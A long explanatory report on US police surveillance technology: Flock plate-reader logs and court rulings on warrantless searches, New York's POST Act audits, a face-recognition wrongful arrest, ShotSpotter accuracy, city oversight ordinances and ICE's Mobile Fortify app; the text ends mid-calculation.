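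Compliance with legal limits also depends on the equipment. In Bangor, Maine, Leonardo cameras kept data longer than the state's 21-day limit, and the company's technicians could not fix the problem when told about it, according to the Institute for Justice.

### Who gets to read the logs

Bakely needed a public copy of the log to prove what Steffman did. A woman in Stow, Massachusetts, who said she had changed her identity to escape an officer's abuse, also discovered his alleged searches through Have I Been Flocked. Reporters' requests led to investigations in Florida, Louisiana and Michigan. Because released logs can expose misuse, departments have a reason to publish them, though some have a reason to withhold them.

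Little Rock, Arkansas, has withheld audit findings on its officers' use of Flock license plate readers. Its police department fired an officer in May 2026 after an audit found that he had searched his ex-girlfriend's plates 28 times in ten days. In October the department suspended three more officers with pay, and the Institute for Justice could not list their names or what they had done. Police departments normally withhold names during an investigation, but disclosing the number of improper searches and how auditors found them would not identify anyone.

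The Electronic Frontier Foundation says Flock, Tiburon's vendor, now removes information that California law requires from its audit records, according to Local News Matters. Without that information, a newspaper could not repeat *The Ark*'s audit.

Releasing camera images is riskier than releasing search logs. In November 2025 a judge in Skagit County, Washington, ruled that pictures from Flock cameras in two towns were public records. Anyone could then have requested them, including stalkers outside the police, until SB 6002 ended that access. A list of searched plates can also tip off a suspect, but removing the plates from the logs would stop people from finding out that an officer had looked them up. One compromise would be to release the plates after a delay, once most investigations are over.

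### Solved crimes and canceled contracts

Flock says its technology helps solve more than a million crimes a year and helped find over 1,000 missing people in July 2026. Police have certainly used plate readers to find wanted people, and Langley often cites the rescue of an abducted girl in Tennessee. The million figure is harder to assess because it counts cases in which the cameras assisted, and nobody knows how many of those police would have solved anyway.

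A March 2025 paper in the *Justice Evaluation Journal*, by Atlantic City's police chief and a professor at Rowan University, concluded that the limited studies so far offer "little evidence" that license plate readers reduce crime, according to Government Technology. Oak Park's oversight board found no evidence that the cameras had played a meaningful role in any investigation there since 2022. Neither finding rules out that the readers help with particular crimes, such as car theft, in places that use them more.

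Institute for Justice (2026) counted 284 local governments that had canceled plate reader contracts or declined to renew them between the start of 2025 and October 22, 2026. The count leaves out those that only paused their cameras or switched vendors. TechSpot reported that Secure Justice, an Oakland group that opposes surveillance, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026. Flock's cameras cover more than 6,000 communities, so most of its customers have stayed.

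Officials who ended license plate reader programs often cited residents' privacy concerns, and some cited misuse. Chesterton, Indiana, ended its program after appointing a special prosecutor to investigate a former police corporal. Cancellations may also encourage more cancellations. The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, said the system had become "less useful" as other governments left it. *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* (Hughes, 2026) reports that some police departments that ended their contracts had to unplug or remove the cameras themselves after Flock ignored requests to take them down.

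## Norfolk and Oklahoma: whether searching camera records needs a warrant

A state law on plate readers protects drivers only in that state, and a police chief can rewrite a department's policy at any time. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution binds every officer in the country, including federal agents. It forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures," and police normally need a warrant to search. To get one, an officer must show a judge probable cause, which for a search means good reason to believe it will turn up evidence of a crime. If police search without a required warrant, a court can suppress what they found, which means prosecutors cannot use it to prove their case at trial.

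These protections apply only if what the police did counts as a search. Federal judges disagree about whether looking up a car's past movements in a plate reader database counts as one.

### What counts as a search

Courts still use the test from *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about a listening device that FBI agents attached to a public phone booth. Under that test, police conduct a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Opening a sealed letter is a search, but watching a public road traditionally was not, because anyone standing there could see the same thing.

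The leading case on tracking drivers is *United States v. Knotts* (1983). Police hid a radio beeper in a drum of chloroform and followed the car that carried it to a cabin in Wisconsin. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not a search, because people who drive on public roads cannot reasonably expect their trips to stay private. It left open whether "dragnet type law enforcement practices" would call for a different rule.

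The third-party doctrine also favored the police. Under it, people who voluntarily give information to a bank or phone company generally cannot object when police get it from the company.

Cheap tracking made both rules harder to defend. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police tracked a man's car by GPS for 28 days. The Court called this a search because officers had physically attached the tracker to the car, but five justices wrote or joined separate opinions suggesting that tracking someone for so long invades privacy even on public roads.

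*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) turned that concern into a ruling. The FBI had obtained 127 days of location records for a robbery suspect's phone, about 101 points a day. Five of the nine justices ruled that this was a search, even though phone companies held the records. A phone goes almost everywhere its owner does, including into homes and doctors' offices, and its records let police trace the past movements of someone they had no reason to watch at the time. The Court held that obtaining seven days of records was a search but did not decide whether obtaining a shorter period would also be one. It also said it was not questioning the use of conventional tools such as security cameras.

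A plate reader is a camera on a public road, as in the older cases, but it also builds up records of the past, as a phone company does. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explained that reading a plate in plain view is ordinarily not a search. The dispute is about whether an officer needs a warrant to query the stored records later.

### 475 photographs in Norfolk

Norfolk, Virginia, has 176 Flock cameras in 75 clusters, and police across the state can search the photographs for 21 days, according to WHRO (2026). Two local drivers, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued the city in 2024 with lawyers from the Institute for Justice. They objected that the city was recording where they drove without suspecting them of anything. They did not claim that an officer had stalked them or a camera had misread their plates.

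Over about four and a half months the cameras photographed the two plaintiffs' cars 475 and 325 times. That is an average of

475 ÷ 137 days = 3.5 photographs a day, and

325 ÷ 137 days = 2.4 photographs a day.

On January 27, 2026, Judge Mark Davis ruled for the city. He applied the standard from *Carpenter*, considering whether the cameras captured the whole of the plaintiffs' movements. In 2021, the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, had used that standard to rule that Baltimore police conducted a search when they looked through pictures from planes that photographed most of the city by day. Davis found that Norfolk's cameras did not capture the whole of the plaintiffs' movements because they record cars only at fixed points on public roads and do not track them constantly (summarized in Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s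 digital evidence*).

The averages partly support Davis, since *Carpenter* involved about 30 times as many location points a day. But a few photographs a day can reveal a lot about someone with regular habits, including when she leaves for work and when her house is likely to be empty.

Davis also warned that the answer could change as the technology expands, WHRO reported. He therefore approved only the cameras Norfolk had during the lawsuit.

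The City of Norfolk (2026) had also tried to end the case on a narrower ground, arguing in its brief that the plaintiffs had no standing, or right to sue, over searches of their plates. Drivers usually cannot tell whether an officer has looked up their cars, so this argument could keep most innocent people out of court. Criminal defendants do not face this obstacle because the search comes up in the case against them, and most rulings on plate readers come from their cases.

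The plaintiffs' lawyers announced an appeal the same day (Institute for Justice, *Hampton Roads Residents Will Appeal Court Decision*, 2026). The ACLU (2026) filed a friend-of-the-court brief with the Fourth Circuit in April. The case was still pending in October.

### Two hours of phone data

In 2019 a man robbed a credit union near Richmond, Virginia. Police had no suspect, so they got a warrant that required Google to disclose which phones had been nearby, a technique called geofencing. The data led them to Okello Chatrie. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that obtaining the data was a search, even though police had obtained only two hours of his location data.

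The Fourth Circuit now has guidance from *Chatrie* that Davis did not have, as WV MetroNews' *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?* (2026) points out. The police can no longer argue that a short period never matters, or that a company's possession of the records settles the question.

The Court's ruling does not settle how complete location records must be to be protected. Google's Location History feature logged a phone about every two minutes, indoors and out, so two hours could produce about 60 points. At the Norfolk averages, the cameras would need 17 to 25 days to photograph a plaintiff's car 60 times, and they would not record her movements inside buildings. Warrantless searches of plate reader records may remain legal if the Court was mainly worried about that fine detail, but they are more likely to be struck down if it was worried about how easily police can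 look into anyone's past.

Lawyers on each side interpret the case law in their own favor. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice told Smalley that the *Chatrie* factors fit plate readers "to a T." Flock Safety's web page *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment*, updated in August 2026, argues that its camera records differ from the phone records in *Carpenter* because the cameras take single images at fixed points.

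### A California plate in Oklahoma

In May 2026 Freddie Alaniz, a deputy sheriff in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, noticed a car with a California plate on the highway. He searched Flock's national database for it, giving his reasons as "traffic violation" and "investigation." According to Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026), a judge found that when Alaniz entered those reasons, he knew only that the plate was from California.

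The database returned a month of records, with more than 50 sightings in several states. Alaniz pulled over the driver, Melisa Kyle, and questioned her about her travels. He searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine.

On October 1 Judge Sara Hill suppressed the evidence. She accepted that the cameras reveal less than phone records do, but rejected the argument that police need no warrant because people drive in public, since people also carry their phones in public. She wrote that a friend might mention having seen your car near a shop last week, but you wouldn't expect a stranger to hand over a month's log of your drives with photographs. She called the system "indiscriminate mass surveillance" and found it unconstitutional because police could catalog someone's whereabouts "over an extended period of time" and use the information for any purpose.

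Kyle's 50 sightings in a month come to fewer than two a day. With 21 days of photographs available, a search would have returned about 73 sightings of one Norfolk plaintiff or 50 of the other. By that measure, police could learn at least as much about the Norfolk drivers, who lost. The comparison is rough because some of the Norfolk photographs may show the same trip past one cluster, and Kyle's records covered several states. Still, the number of sightings does not explain why the cases came out differently. *Chatrie* was decided between them, and Hill cited it repeatedly.

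It also helped Kyle that Alaniz had no reason to suspect her of anything, whereas police usually look up a plate because they are investigating a reported crime. Flock expects an appeal to overturn the ruling, which it says conflicts with several recent decisions in Oklahoma.

### The rulings the other way

After *Chatrie* but before Hill's decision, another federal judge considered the cameras in *United States v. Riley*. Orin Kerr, a Stanford law professor who specializes in the Fourth Amendment, described the case in Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026). Police investigating two kidnappings had searched the cameras of two California cities and obtained four photographs from each showing where the defendant had been. In September Judge Virginia Phillips ruled that this was not a Fourth Amendment search, because police could not have reconstructed his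 complete routes, even with information from other sources.

In November a defendant in Alabama, accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex, asked Judge Bill Lewis to follow Hill. Lewis refused, according to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026). He relied on the rule from *Knotts* and described each record as a snapshot of a car on a public road. Hill had written that more cameras could become like a fleet of drones over a city. Lewis replied that a court "may not speculate about what the future may hold for Flock's capabilities."

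His reply is a fair response to that passage, but it doesn't address the rest of her decision, which relied on a month of records the deputy had actually obtained.

State courts have considered the question for longer. In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), Massachusetts police had checked how often a suspected drug dealer crossed two bridges to Cape Cod over three months. The state's highest court held that people have a protected interest in their public movements as a whole, but that records from two bridges revealed too little of his movements to infringe it. A Virginia trial judge suppressed Flock evidence in *Commonwealth v. Bell* (2024), which Flock describes on its legal page as the one contrary ruling.

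The main decisions on phones and cameras do not follow a simple count of records.

| Decision | What police obtained or recorded | A search? |
|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter* (2018) | 127 days of phone records, about 101 points a day | Yes |
| *McCarthy* (2020) | A car's crossings of two bridges over three months | No |
| Norfolk (January 2026) | 475 and 325 photographs in about four and a half months | No |
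| *Chatrie* (June 2026) | Two hours of phone locations | Yes |
| *Riley* (September 2026) | Four photographs from each of two cities | No |
| Oklahoma (October 2026) | More than 50 sightings in a month | Yes |

Appeals courts will have to settle the question for whole regions, and two besides the Fourth Circuit are considering it. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, heard arguments in July, and the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, heard them in early October.

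### Tokson and Kerr

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, argues in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026) that recent federal and state cases indicate that plate readers are unconstitutional. His earlier research on how judges applied *Carpenter* helps explain why the question is open. He found that they paid most attention to how revealing the data was, how much of it police had collected, and whether people had given it up automatically. A plate reader records every passing driver automatically, which favors requiring a warrant. The other two factors depend on the search, because a month of sightings across several states is far more revealing than four photographs.

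Tokson's title goes too far if it is read as a count of decisions. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) describes the lawsuits as almost uniformly unsuccessful, and notes that a California judge dismissed a challenge to San Jose's cameras under the state constitution the day after Hill ruled. A ruling in Alabama also went against the challengers two weeks after Tokson's article. His argument is stronger as a forecast, because most of the challengers' losses came before *Chatrie*.

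Kerr doubts that courts can find a stable compromise. In a lecture published as Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* (2026), he argues that there are two coherent answers: using the cameras is always a search, or it is never one on public roads. He expects courts to move toward these extremes.

He gives two reasons why a middle position is hard to maintain. Police could easily get around a rule based on the number of cameras, because if 200 made a network unconstitutional, a city would buy 199. A rule that treated combining records from different cameras as a search would be hard to apply, because detectives have always connected scattered facts, and courts would have to say at what point doing so becomes a search.

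Kerr had made a related criticism of *McCarthy* in 2020 on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. Under that decision, whether a query counts as a search depends on how much it reveals. But an officer who wants to obey the law needs to know whether a query is a search before running it, when he can't yet see the results.

A town's camera count is also a poor measure of what its police can learn, because an officer in a town with five cameras may be able to search tens of thousands belonging to other agencies. Davis's warning about expansion has the same weakness if it refers only to Norfolk's own cameras.

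Hill's decision takes the kind of middle position that Kerr distrusts, because "an extended period of time" has no fixed length. But both extremes have problems too. Treating every query as a search would require an officer to have a warrant, or a recognized exception, to ask where a reported stolen car was last seen. If no query were a search, police could keep records of every trip every driver makes and look through them at will.

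A time limit avoids some of Kerr's objections, because an officer chooses the dates before running a query. The Court itself used seven days in *Carpenter*. After *Chatrie*, however, the Court would have to explain why two hours of phone records need more protection than several days of camera records. The best answer is probably that phone records are much more detailed, but that depends on how revealing camera records are, which is disputed.

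Legislatures have an easier task than courts because they can choose a number without deriving it from the Constitution. In *License Plate Reader Searches Should Require a Warrant*, Wheeler wants states to require warrants by statute for searches of past records and to treat live alerts for stolen cars separately. Whether police need a warrant would then depend on what the officer is doing, regardless of the number of cameras.

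### What a warrant would change

A warrant rule would stop searches like the one Alaniz ran, since no judge would find probable cause in a California plate. Illinois had to rely on written promises from outside agencies, but a constitutional rule would also require the Texas officer who searched for a woman after an abortion, and federal immigration agents, to have a warrant or an exception, such as an emergency that threatens someone's life. The emergency exception might well have covered the Texas search, if her family did fear for her safety.

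Wheeler thinks requiring warrants for past records would not seriously impede investigations. Experts told Smalley that a warrant requirement would make the technology significantly less valuable to police. Both may be right, because the effect depends on the kind of search. A detective with a robbery suspect's plate can usually explain to a judge why the car's movements matter. But Norfolk police averaged about 315 searches a day over two years. One warrant could cover many of these, but officers could not write a separate application for each quick check.

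A warrant rule is hardest to apply to searches that begin without a plate number, such as a request for every white pickup that passed a murder scene. A judge might see such a request as an attempt to search everyone on the road. In August 2026 a Mississippi federal judge, citing *Chatrie*, ruled that warrants for "tower dumps," which collect records of the phones that used a particular cell tower, are unconstitutionally general. If other courts treat such searches of plate records the same way, even a warrant would not permit them.

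Private ownership of the cameras would probably not stop courts from requiring a warrant for queries, since *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both concerned data held by companies. Ownership matters more to whether recording the cars is itself a search. *Flock Camera Systems May Face a Constitutional Reckoning*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that Flock is an arm of the state for this purpose because it works under government contracts, probably gets most of its income from them and puts its cameras on public property. If courts accepted that argument, cities would have to defend collecting the data as well as each search of it.

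A warrant requirement would do much less to stop officers who stalk people. Chief Steffman had no legitimate reason for any of his searches, and the requirement would not have stopped him unless the software blocked searches without a warrant. The risk of having evidence suppressed does not deter an officer who never intends to bring a case, so departments would still have to check their search logs.

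Warrants also would not prevent gunpoint stops after a misread plate, because those stops usually begin with a live alert rather than a search of old records. A judge who approves a warrant relies on the officer's account, as the judges did in the cases of Porcha Woodruff and Angela Lipps.

Wheeler would also let police keep the records longer if they needed a warrant to search them. He considers quick deletion a poor safeguard because it does not stop illegal searches of recent data and destroys evidence that could solve crimes. But keeping records longer would also let an officer who evades the warrant rule search more of them, so Wheeler's proposal makes sense only if the software enforces the rule.

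## New York City: a disclosure law, its inspectors and an audited contract

Courts usually consider a surveillance tool only after police have used it on somebody, but New York City tried to inform the public earlier. Its Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, which Mayor Bill de Blasio signed in July 2020, requires the New York Police Department (NYPD) to publish a policy for each surveillance technology it uses. Residents may comment on the drafts, and city inspectors review the results. The act does not give the City Council a vote on purchases. It also does not limit the crimes for which police may use a tool, whereas Maryland's face recognition law does.

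### What the police must publish

Each "impact and use policy" covers ten subjects, including what the technology can do, the rules for using it, how long police keep the data and which outside agencies can get it. According to NYPD's *POST Act* page, the department must post a draft at least 90 days before it uses a new tool. Drafts for tools it already had were due on January 11, 2021. Residents had 45 days to comment, and the department published the final versions that April.

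*Above the Law*, a 2021 report by an advocacy group, criticized the act for only requiring police to disclose their tools and found that they had still fallen short twice. The act also requires the inspector general for the NYPD, who works in the city's Department of Investigation, to assess each year whether police follow their published policies, describe any violations and recommend changes.

### Policies too vague to audit

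The inspectors could not do most of that job the first time because the policies contained too few specific commitments to compare with what officers did. The New York City Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD’s Response to the POST Act* (2022) found that the 36 policies covered the required subjects, but that many used the same general wording for very different tools. They did not clearly name the agencies that could receive data or say how long police would keep it.

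The police had also put several tools under one policy. They argued that many of the tools worked similarly and that the act did not require an inventory. The inspectors replied that grouping tools let the department add a new one to an old policy and start using it without the 90-day notice. The inspectors could not tell which policy governed Digidog, a remotely operated robot.

One gap came from the act itself, which required police to describe any unequal effect that a policy might have on protected groups, but not the effect of the technology it covered. Only five of the 36 policies also discussed the technology's effect.

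The inspectors made 15 recommendations, and at the start of 2026 they still listed 11 as rejected. Their second review, announced in the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024), examined five tools that police had introduced in 2023. None had its own policy. Police had covered four by adding to existing policies and the fifth, Digidog, within another policy.

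The third review, in December 2024, covered drones (Pozarycki, 2024, *NYPD’s eye-in-the-sky drone program violated its own public disclosure policy*). The published policy left out some of what the drones could do, and it implied that one technical unit ran the flights when other units were also flying drones independently. The police accepted all ten recommendations this time.

Jocelyn Strauber, then the investigation commissioner, told the council in February 2025 that auditing every tool each year was not feasible, according to citymeetings.nyc's *DOI's approach to annual POST Act audits* (2025). Her office instead chose a few tools of particular public concern. The two investigations the inspectors published in 2025 covered social media and a gang database, and the next POST Act review did not come out until November 2026. The city has had four POST Act reviews in more than six years,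 and each covered only part of what police use.

### The 2025 amendments

The New York City Council's *City Council Passes Expanded POST Act Legislative Package to Strengthen Transparency* (2025) describes three bills that the council passed in April 2025 to close these gaps. They became law in May without the mayor's signature, and the police had rewritten all their policies by February 4, 2026. The New York City Department of Investigation's *Twelfth Annual Report on 26 Publicly Issued Reports* (2026) describes the progress of the changes as of April 2026.

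| Problem in 2022 | What the 2025 laws require | Inspectors' assessment, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Different tools under one policy | A policy for each distinct technology | Done |
| No discussion of a tool's unequal effects | Discussion of the technology as well as the policy | Done |
| No record of each transfer of data to another agency | A tracking system | Police accept it but have not finished it |
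| No regular audits of face recognition | Audits | Police accept them but have not shown they are in place |
| Inspectors could not see the data terms in vendors' contracts | Police must hand them over | Still marked "rejected" |

The "rejected" label in the last row appears to conflict with the City Council's Local Law 54, which since 2025 has required the police to give inspectors those terms, along with lists of newly acquired and discontinued tools. The label may only record the department's original answer. If it is current, the police are refusing to provide information the law requires.

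The police had been sending inspectors updates twice a year that listed no newly acquired technology. To check that, an inspector would need records of purchases, gifts and trial agreements, because the department will leave out of its own list anything it does not count as a new tool.

A separate New York City Council (2025) law, which took effect on September 1, 2025, requires police to report how many images they searched with face recognition. They must report possible matches separately from rejected images and searches that found no match, and felonies separately from misdemeanors.

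### Trevis Williams

A 2025 case shows why the searches that find nobody matter. In February a woman told police that a man delivering packages for Amazon had exposed himself to her in a Manhattan apartment building. She described him as about 5 feet 6 inches tall and 160 pounds. In April police arrested Trevis Williams, who is 6 feet 2 inches tall and about 70 pounds heavier than the man she described.

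The detective had sent surveillance video to the Facial Identification Section (FIS), the unit that normally runs the department's searches, but it found no match. A few hours later the same detective filed a report of a "possible FIS match." The Legal Aid Society (2025), the public defenders who represented the defendant, wrote in a letter that records show the match came from the Special Activities Unit, part of the Intelligence Division.

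If the culprit has no photo in the gallery, "no match" is the correct answer. Searching again with different software, settings or photographs creates another chance of returning a lookalike. The specialists had found nobody, but the label on the report hid that first result, so anyone reading the file would have thought they had found Williams.

Williams had a mug shot from a misdemeanor arrest over a fight. Atlanta Black Star (2025) reported that police put him in a photo lineup with five other men and the woman picked him. Williams told police he had been driving home from his job in Connecticut at the time. They held him for two days. *Man's wrongful arrest puts NYPD's use of facial recognition tech under scrutiny* (Cranmore, 2025) reports that Williams said the difference in size had made him angry, and notes that the main thing the two men had in common was that both were Black.

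His lawyer, Diane Akerman, said prosecutors continued the case after the defense told them it had evidence that he was nowhere near the building. The prosecutors eventually dropped it. The New York Times (2025) publicized the case that August.

The department's published policy treated a match as a lead that could not by itself justify an arrest. Police could say they had met that rule because they also had a witness. But unlike Detroit's settlement, the policy did not require evidence independent of the man's face before a lineup. It also did not require officers to compare a suspect's height with the victim's description. Disclosure did not stop the second search, but it let Legal Aid argue that the search broke the published rules.

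The current version, NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), dates from the February rewrite. The department has also written the guidelines the inspectors requested in 2022 on how analysts may alter a probe image. But the audits the inspectors recommended cover the Facial Identification Section, and if the department audits only that unit, it will miss searches like the one that produced Williams's name.

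### The newest review

The inspectors turned to face recognition in the review they released on November 17, 2026. They found that police largely comply with the POST Act but have gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. The police said they were reviewing the findings.

The figure for searches run without a supervisor's check comes from a weaker source, CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face recognition. It reports that about 8,700 of roughly 26,000 searches, or a third, went unchecked. If that is right, New York has skipped the check in far more searches than Detroit has run since 2020.

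Legal Aid counts seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition in five years of cases. The ACLU counts at least fifteen in the whole country, and finding seven through one city's public defenders suggests that the national list is missing many.

### How ShotSpotter decides that a noise is a gunshot

A POST Act policy covers ten subjects, but not how often the tool is right. New Yorkers have a public measurement of errors for one police system, ShotSpotter, because the city comptroller, the elected official who audits city agencies, examined the contract.

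ShotSpotter listens for gunfire. Its maker, SoundThinking, puts microphones on rooftops and poles, and CBS News reported in 2024 that New York had more than 2,000 of them. When several pick up a loud, sudden noise, software compares the times at which it reached each one. Sound travels about 343 meters a second, so if a bang reaches one microphone half a second before another, its source is

343 × 0.5 = about 170 meters

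closer to the first. That places the source somewhere on a curve between them. A third microphone supplies another curve, and the noise came from where the curves cross.

The software then estimates whether the noise was gunfire, a firework or something else. A reviewer employed by the company listens to the recording, looks at the shape of the sound wave and usually decides within a minute whether to alert police. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that reviewers overruled the software about 10 percent of the time. Echoes, fireworks and backfiring cars can mislead both the software and the reviewers.

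### What the comptroller found

In June 2024 the New York City Comptroller's *NYPD’s ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System* (2024) reported that 13 percent of the alerts officers responded to in June 2023 were confirmed shootings. Of the 940 alerts, officers confirmed 122 as shootings, determined that 47 were unfounded and could not confirm or rule out the other 771. Across the months the auditors sampled, the confirmed share ranged from 8 to 20 percent.

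Officers arrived faster after ShotSpotter alerts than after 911 calls about gunfire, but they spent thousands of hours on alerts that they could not confirm. The department had committed more than $54 million to the service from 2014 to December 2024, according to Smart Cities Dive.

SoundThinking objected that the auditors were using the wrong measure. In *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report's Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter*, three of its representatives, William Bratton, Morial and Clark (2024), said they were mystified by an attack on the system while shootings were rising. Bratton is the former police commissioner who later oversaw the report on the New Orleans truck attack.

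The company's strongest point is that an officer who finds no shell casing has not shown that nobody fired. A revolver does not eject casings, a shooter can pick them up, and officers can miss them in the dark. The June 2023 figures show how much depends on this. If every unsettled alert was false, the system was right 122 times out of 940, or 13 percent. If every one was a real shot, it was right

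(122 + 771) ÷ 940 = 95 percent

of the time. The audit cannot say where in that range the truth lies. The headline that ShotSpotter is wrong 87 percent of the time therefore goes beyond the evidence, and so does any claim that the alerts are nearly all correct.

SoundThinking has advertised 97 percent accuracy, based on an analysis it paid for. That analysis counted an alert as correct unless a police customer reported an error, a weakness shared by Flock's count of "human-reported" mistakes. Tests with staged gunfire and fireworks would provide better evidence, because testers would know the source, time and place of each noise.

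The auditors' criticism of the contract is stronger because it does not depend on what happened to the 771 alerts. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024) found that the company generally met its performance targets, which penalize it for missed shootings but not for false alerts. A reviewer who is unsure about a noise therefore has a reason to send officers. Police records also show that officers recovered a gun in fewer than 1 percent of responses, which casts doubt on how much the alerts help even when the shots are real.

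### Chicago's study and what followed

Chicago's inspector general had reached a similar result in August 2021. Of 50,176 alerts from January 2020 through May 2021, police recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556, or 9.1 percent. Only 2.1 percent of the alerts could be linked to a documented investigatory stop, in which officers detain someone on suspicion. The inspector general acknowledged that missing records might explain part of this, but said police records at the time were too poor to evaluate the technology.

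The Chicago study also found reports in which officers gave a neighborhood's frequent ShotSpotter alerts as part of their reason for stopping or searching a person, even when no particular alert had brought them there. False alerts could therefore contribute to stops and searches long after officers had responded to them.

Mayor Brandon Johnson had campaigned on ending the contract, and the service stopped in September 2024, although majorities on the city council had voted to keep it. More than two years later, the city was still changing its plan to test gunshot detection (CBS News, *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*). On November 18, 2026, the council gave the city's chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract for a replacement or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*).

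In February 2025, *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) announced that Brad Lander, then New York City comptroller, had sent back the police department's renewal of its ShotSpotter contract. The original terms allowed a renewal until December 2027. The new package added an option for a further year, at $85,097 per square mile, and the police had signed it without the required legal approvals. Lander said that the audit did not affect his decision, because the comptroller may refuse to register a contract only on procedural grounds.

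His refusal did not end the service, and the police could submit a corrected renewal. The audit had shown that the contract did nothing to discourage false alerts, but the comptroller had no power to require better terms.

### Cities where the council must vote first

Seattle, Oakland and San Diego give their councils a vote on surveillance tools in general. New York's act adapts the same model law, Community Control Over Police Surveillance, but leaves out the council vote.

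| City | Law in force | Who advises the council |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 2017 | A working group that reviews a report on each tool |
| Oakland | 2018 | The Privacy Advisory Commission |
| San Diego | 2022 | The Privacy Advisory Board |

These laws cover more than face recognition, unlike the 2022 New Orleans ordinance. They generally apply to equipment a city already owns as well as new purchases, so there is a lot to review. Seattle was still reviewing older police tools in 2022, five years after its ordinance. San Diego gave itself one year to review hundreds of existing technologies, then extended the deadline by three years.

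Outright refusals seem rare. San Diego's council approved 500 streetlight cameras with plate readers in August 2023, although its advisory board opposed them. Oakland's council approved a Flock contract in December 2025 after the city's privacy commission recommended against it. There is no known national count of refusals, and one would miss the requests that a review discourages. Seattle's council set aside money for gunshot detection in late 2023, on condition that the system went through the surveillance review. The mayor's office dropped the plan in 2024, when the budget was under strain.

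Councils have more often attached conditions, such as annual reports on use and limits on how long police may keep data. Whether police follow these conditions depends on the kind of inspection that New York found difficult. Oakland residents can also enforce their ordinance by suing the city over violations, which New Yorkers cannot do under the POST Act.

The people who fill in the forms can also leave out important information. Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft studied Seattle's ordinance in *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (2019) and found that city employees had in notable cases failed to identify tools on the city's own list as relying on machine learning. A council reading such a report would not know to ask about error rates.

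Police can avoid a vote by using somebody else's system, as officers in Austin and San Francisco did for face searches. Oakland's ordinance covers formal agreements to do this, but an informal favor may leave no agreement to review. A council can also weaken its own rules. San Diego's council narrowed the city's ordinance in early 2024 after city staff complained that it covered too much routine equipment.

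San Diego adopted its law because of an earlier vote on "smart" streetlights. In 2016 the council approved the purchase of thousands of them. The city had presented the lights as a way to save energy and collect traffic data, and had not mentioned police use. The lights had cameras, and police began using the footage in 2018, before most residents or council members knew they could.

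## Mobile Fortify: face recognition on US immigration agents' phones

City councils in Oakland and San Diego can refuse a tool that their own police want, but they have no say over federal agents in their cities. Since May 20, 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents have had Mobile Fortify, a phone app that photographs a person's face and searches for it in government databases. Eight months after the launch, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs ICE, still listed the app's pre-deployment testing as "in progress."

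### What happens when an agent scans a face

The app can photograph a face, take fingerprints through the phone's camera and read identity documents. It sends the data to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another DHS agency, whose systems do the matching. These details come from the department's inventory of its AI uses, republished in DHS AI Explorer's *Mobile Fortify*. NEC, a Japanese company, supplies CBP with the matching software. ICE has no contract with NEC and stated in the inventory that it did not train, test or evaluate the models behind the app.

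Mobile Fortify runs photographs taken on the street through the Traveler Verification Service, which CBP built to check passengers' faces at airports and border crossings. A match brings up the person's name, date of birth, nationality and any deportation order from an immigration judge. If no face matches, the agent can take fingerprints for a second search, according to Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper-thin oversight*.

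404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* cites ICE user manuals for its figure of 200 million images in the gallery. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports 1.2 billion images in the databases the app draws on. Both figures may be right if a scan does not search every stored image.

Nobody may refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs, including those of US citizens, for 15 years, according to an internal DHS document described in 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*. Stanley quotes department documents showing that CBP also keeps photographs that match nobody. At airports, US citizens may decline the face check, and CBP says it deletes citizens' photographs within 12 hours.

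### Two names for one woman

Illinois and Chicago sued DHS in January 2026, alleging that the department had used the app more than 100,000 times since about June 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. The department has not published an error rate for the app.

An immigration agent described the best-documented error when he testified in a federal lawsuit over arrests in Oregon. He said two scans of a handcuffed woman returned two different names. He rated the first result "a maybe." When she did not answer to that name, the agents took another picture, and he was no surer of the second result. The app did not show a confidence level for either match, so he had to compare the faces by eye.

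DHS told reporters in early 2026 that the app uses a deliberately high matching threshold. In Oregon, at least one wrong person cleared it. Suppose the threshold were as strict as the one in NIST's mugshot test, where the best algorithm made one false match in about 4 billion comparisons. Scanning 1,000 people who are not in the gallery would then return about

1,000 × 200,000,000 ÷ 4,000,000,000 = 50 wrong candidates with the smaller gallery, and

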